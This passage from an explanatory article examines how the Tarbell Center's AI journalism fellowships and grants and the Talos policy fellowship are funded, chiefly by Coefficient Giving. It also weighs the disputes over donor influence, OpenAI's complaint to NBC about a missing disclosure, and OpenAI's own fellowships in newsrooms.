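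Tarbell also began paying for individual stories. On its early fundraising page, it estimated that only a few dozen journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, and said reporters often lacked the time for long investigations. It offered grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for work on the harms of AI, the companies that build it and the lobbying around its regulation. One grant supported an investigation into the American weapons company Anduril and its ambitions in Britain. Another paid for a *Le Monde* article on how to test whether AI models are safe.

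Tarbell also created residencies for senior writers. Nathaniel Popper, formerly of the *New York Times*, spent six months researching AI and then became an editor at Bloomberg. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at the magazine *Rest of World*, used a residency to cover AI in China. Hashim's 2024 residency became a permanent job running Transformer, which covers AI for people in government and industry. Transformer had just over 6,000 subscribers by September 2025, and the plan was to reach 40,000 in 2026 with a staff of five.

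With Transformer, Tarbell became a publisher as well as a trainer of journalists. Fellows' stories go through their hosts' editors, but Tarbell is responsible for what Transformer publishes. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* acknowledges that the publication has some core views about AI and promises to publish a wide range of opinion beyond them.

Tarbell's plan for 2026 also included a $500,000 trial of grants to whole newsrooms. That October, it launched a larger programme, on which it pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Tarbell gave $480,000 to "Machine Gods", a video podcast made in partnership with NPR by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of the podcast "Hard Fork". It also gave NPR's Power and Influence team $250,000 to cover how AI affects politics.

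The podcast was an unexpected choice because the employee who explained Tarbell's openness to other views had also written that it valued established news outlets, especially for text, and left podcasts and video to others. The partnership with NPR makes the choice less of a departure. Tarbell also already knew Newton, whose publication Platformer had been one of the fellowship's hosts for 2025. But Roose and Newton already had an audience, and might have found another backer more easily than a local paper hoping to hire its first AI reporter.

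New grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, with larger ones possible, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. At $500,000 each, Tarbell would have to make 19 more grants in about 15 months to meet the pledge, with a staff of 12. Abu-Fadel put its earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure cannot include the fellows' stipends, since 25 placements at even $35,000 each would have cost $875,000. It also seems low for the reporting grants, since Tarbell had planned to give $350,000 in 2025 and $800,000 in 2026. Either Tarbell gave much less than it planned, or the $400,000 covers only some of the grants.

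Crosson has some preparation for the task, having designed Training for Good's grantmaking course and then run Tarbell for four years. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists Tarbell's priorities for the new fund, which include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, AI policy in the United States, Britain and the EU, developments in China, and AI's effects on jobs and its potential benefits. Newsrooms can apply until 11 December 2026, and Tarbell has yet to award most of the $10 million.

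## Who paid for the fellowships, and the dispute over their influence

After the seed grant from its incubator, Training for Good relied mainly on donors in the effective altruism movement. Two of the movement's grant funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, paid for early programmes in 2022. Since then, the largest donor to both fellowships has been Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up to give away their fortune. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

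| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | About $114,000 | Training for Good's early programmes |
| 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | Training for Good's early programmes |
| 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | About $69,000 | Training for Good's early programmes |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $575,000, later raised to $999,000 | Tarbell Fellowship; Training for Good's running costs |
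| 2024 or 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $662,378 | Talos Network, general support |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $461,069 (two grants) | Two cohorts of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship; Training for Good's running costs |
| July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $129,000 | Talos Fellowship |
| September 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $807,000 | Tarbell Center, general support |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. The $593,334 grant is the only one from 2022 that also appears in Manifund's grants database, which lists it as Tarbell's. Open Philanthropy first listed its Tarbell grant at $575,000. Longterm Wiki, which copies the foundation's records, gives the higher figure and dates the increase to February 2025. The January 2025 date for Open Philanthropy's EU grants comes from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for grants. Talos had already taken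 over the fellowship by then, so Open Philanthropy may have committed the money earlier. The grant in Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* was probably made after Talos launched in 2024 and before Open Philanthropy changed its name.

### One large donor

By late 2026, Manifund's database listed about $26 million in grants to Tarbell. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of that in five grants. Another 8% came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI. The institute gave $150,000, less than 1% of the total.

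The database lists 11 funders, which makes Tarbell's support look broader than it is. Six of them gave a total of $28,650 through the donation site Manifund. Tarbell returned all of it in September 2026, saying it objected to Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case. Without those six, five funders remain, but the database also omits some donors. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists seven others, including ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, without amounts.

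Tarbell could afford to give up $28,650 to avoid an unwelcome association, but not Coefficient's $23 million. The other funders in the database gave a total of $2.9 million over four years. Unless Tarbell has found a large new donor, most of the $10 million it has pledged to newsrooms will have to come from Coefficient.

Marcus Abramovitch, who gave Tarbell $7,500 through Manifund, disliked its efforts to raise money beyond Open Philanthropy and called such campaigns "a sort of tragedy of the commons". He presumably thinks small donors could otherwise support projects a large foundation won't fund. That makes sense if the aim is to get the most from the movement's money, but a newsroom worried about its reputation would prefer Tarbell to have several large donors who disagree with one another.

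Talos also depends on Coefficient. It told potential donors that most of its budget had historically come from Coefficient, and it expected previous donors to cover about 80% of the €2.5 million it planned to spend in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's $129,000 is about a twentieth of that planned spending.

### The complaint to NBC News

The dispute over Tarbell's funding became public after NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), a story by a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and said OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story.

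According to Tani (2025) in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the author and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The institute's share of Tarbell's money is small, and there is no sign that it had anything to do with the story, but readers should know when a group in an article helps pay the reporter. But the complaint gives no reason to doubt the reporting. The accusation was already public when NBC's story ran. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) had covered the same dispute in Puck a day earlier, after the general counsel of the nonprofit Encode wrote publicly about receiving a subpoena. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

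Crosson told Tani that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That fairly describes the complaint as Tani reported it, but it does not explain why the disclosure was missing. OpenAI declined to comment. Tarbell asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, according to Abu-Fadel. Since Tarbell pays a fellow's entire salary, it could make disclosure a condition of the placement.

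### The wider criticism

In November 2025, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, accused donors who fear AI of funding reporters who amplify those fears. The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, models that mislead their users and the electricity used by data centres.

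The review is weak evidence of bias because it includes no counts and does not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who were also writing about safety and regulation in 2025. Cheating and electricity use have little to do with the catastrophes that most worry Tarbell's main donors. The Examiner acknowledged that fellows had also written favourable stories, but argued that negative headlines attract more attention. If so, editors have a reason to run negative stories regardless of who pays the reporter.

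The Examiner's point about newsroom budgets is stronger. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025. When a newsroom cuts staff, an outside salary can determine which subjects still have a reporter. Tarbell's 2025 class had 16 fellows, up from seven in 2024, so this effect is growing.

Tani, Semafor's media editor, was more sympathetic. Tani wrote that the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Tani also described Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, and one would expect the fellows not to criticize that company if the fellowship existed to serve a donor's commercial interests.

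Even so, Tani advised editors to be cautious about taking journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view when trust in the media is at a record low. Semafor had hosted a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks and published none of the fellow's work. Tani did not say why. He asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media about the arrangement, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

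### Tarbell's firewalls and what they leave open

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and it names donors who give more than $10,000. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under their hosts' editors. Coefficient's communications director, Naina Bajekal, said the foundation was not involved in coverage decisions. Kevin Roose, whose new podcast has a Tarbell grant, said Tarbell did not interfere when it worked with Casey Newton's publication Platformer.

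All these people have an interest in defending the arrangement. But neither Tani nor the Examiner reported a case of Tarbell or a donor changing a story, and a host's editors would have good reason to resist any attempt.

The firewalls apply once a fellow starts work in a newsroom. By then, Tarbell has already narrowed the subject to AI, screened the applicants before newsrooms see them and trained those it accepts. Its smaller grants also favour certain topics. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists six, which largely match the newsroom fund's priorities, including scrutiny of AI companies.

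This selection can affect coverage even if every story is accurate. Paying for more reporters to investigate AI companies will probably lead to more damaging stories about OpenAI. That gives OpenAI a reason to object, though the public may benefit from the extra scrutiny.

Open Philanthropy's description of its 2023 grant supports the critics more than anything in the Examiner's review does. The foundation placed the grant in a focus area called "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". This does not mean that it expected fellows to promote concern about such risks in their articles, since a foundation may simply use whichever budget fits best. But the category makes it harder to present the grant as support for journalism alone.

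Tarbell says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". In practice, understanding and alignment can be difficult to separate, because an interviewer who shares Tarbell's view that most sceptical journalists have not studied the evidence could easily mistake an applicant's scepticism for ignorance. Newsrooms can reject the candidates Tarbell sends them, but they cannot choose someone it has turned down. If Tarbell published its work tests and scoring criteria, outsiders could better judge whether well-informed sceptics have a fair chance.

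Even with editorial independence, a newsroom that hopes for another fellow or a large grant has a reason to avoid investigating Tarbell or Coefficient. Personal ties could make such an investigation harder. Bajekal is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four fellows, so a *Time* reporter investigating Coefficient might have to call a former boss. This influence is hard to prove or rule out because a story that nobody pursues leaves no evidence. Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, promises to disclose the relationship when it reports on a funder, but this only helps when it publishes such a story.

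Other foundations also try to change how journalists cover AI. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* describes a $525,000 grant to train 1,000 journalists and turn policy debate towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Ford is at least as open as Tarbell about the direction it prefers, and seems to want less attention on the speculative dangers that concern Tarbell's donors. But its grant comes to $525 per journalist, while a Tarbell fellow's salary now starts at $75,000. Journalists who take a course return to jobs their employers pay for, so they can ignore what they learned without risking their income.

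American public television has a stricter standard than a firewall. PBS tells producers to avoid any perception, justified or not, that funders have influenced their professional judgement. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the public broadcaster WNET returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation to remove any such perception, less than three months after the series it funded had begun. The magazine notes that such cases are rare, and applying this standard everywhere would rule out a lot of useful journalism. The standard would still be hard for a programme with Tarbell's funding to meet. Tarbell's first large grants went to NPR, another public broadcaster, so the question of perception is likely to come up again.

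### OpenAI's money in newsrooms

OpenAI funds newsroom fellowships too. In October 2024, the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, launched a programme with OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI said each company would provide $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits. Eleven news organisations received grants to hire a fellow for two years, mainly to help make the business sustainable, according to the Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Collaborative and Fellowship Program*. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI committed another $10 million in September 2026, half of it in credits. Microsoft had not decided whether to renew its support.

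These fellows are engineers, and according to OpenAI Academy's *Building and Scaling AI in News Organizations*, they build tools for tasks such as archive search, translation and transcription. One built a chatbot that searches the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s archives, and two other newsrooms later adapted it. The fellows do not report on OpenAI, so they do not have the conflict of interest that arose at NBC.

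The programme creates a different kind of dependence, on a supplier's credits. The *Inquirer* recently processed more than 270,000 archive images at about five cents each, roughly $13,500 in total, and its technology chief told Nieman Lab he would much rather use OpenAI's credits than the newspaper's money. A newsroom that builds its tools with these credits has a commercial relationship with a company its reporters cover, and it may find it expensive to change suppliers when the credits run out.

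Some evidence suggests that the programme leaves newsrooms free to be cautious about AI. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) recalls hiring two of the fellows at the investigative outlet ProPublica and never feeling a need to abandon its careful approach. Like Roose's account of Tarbell, this comes from someone who benefited from the money.

Critics can fairly point out that OpenAI objects to one outside subsidy while providing another, but this does not make its complaint about NBC's disclosure any less valid. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) handled a similar conflict of interest better. It disclosed that OpenAI had a licensing agreement with Axios and was helping to fund its expansion into new cities, and said that Axios had editorial independence. Readers were told about the funding, although they still have to trust the assurance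 of independence, as they do Tarbell's.

### Subsidised staff in Brussels

A similar concern about policymaking applies to Talos. If one foundation pays for many of the junior people who work on AI policy, its priorities may gain influence without anyone voting for them. Critics have made this argument about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington. According to Tani, Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon and that Horizon had funded fellows working on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. The Examiner has also criticised Horizon, saying its fellows sometimes work on policies that affect the goals of effective altruists.

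Neither Tani nor the Examiner mentioned Talos. Horizon's fellows in the Senate worked directly for legislators, whereas most of the hosts Talos names are think tanks, whose papers officials can ignore. Once Talos alumni take permanent jobs at a public body such as the EU AI Office, the public pays their salaries and Coefficient no longer has any control over their income.

Think tanks can still influence the law, and a policymaker reading a paper may not realise that someone other than the think tank paid its author. Some hosts are open about this, such as the Centre for Future Generations, which publicly introduced its new staff as Talos fellows. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk, helps fund the fellowship's training of European policy staff and also appears on Talos's list of placement hosts.

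Talos also wants to place more fellows inside government, which would make it more like Horizon. It has told donors that public institutions and think tanks can be sensitive about who funds outside fellows, and that rules may prevent them from accepting staff paid entirely by a single American donor. It said its reliance on Coefficient was probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of high-impact placement. Talos presents this mainly as a practical problem, but a public body that refuses such staff may be protecting itself from the influence that critics fear.

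Talos's solution was to raise €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten fellows at its own estimate of €20,000 per placement. The money may satisfy a rule about who pays a fellow's salary, but it would be only 8% of the 2026 budget. Coefficient could still be paying for most of the recruitment, selection and training that bring those fellows to a ministry. Talos hopes the smaller donations will help it win larger grants from European foundations, which would do more to reduce its dependence on Coefficient.
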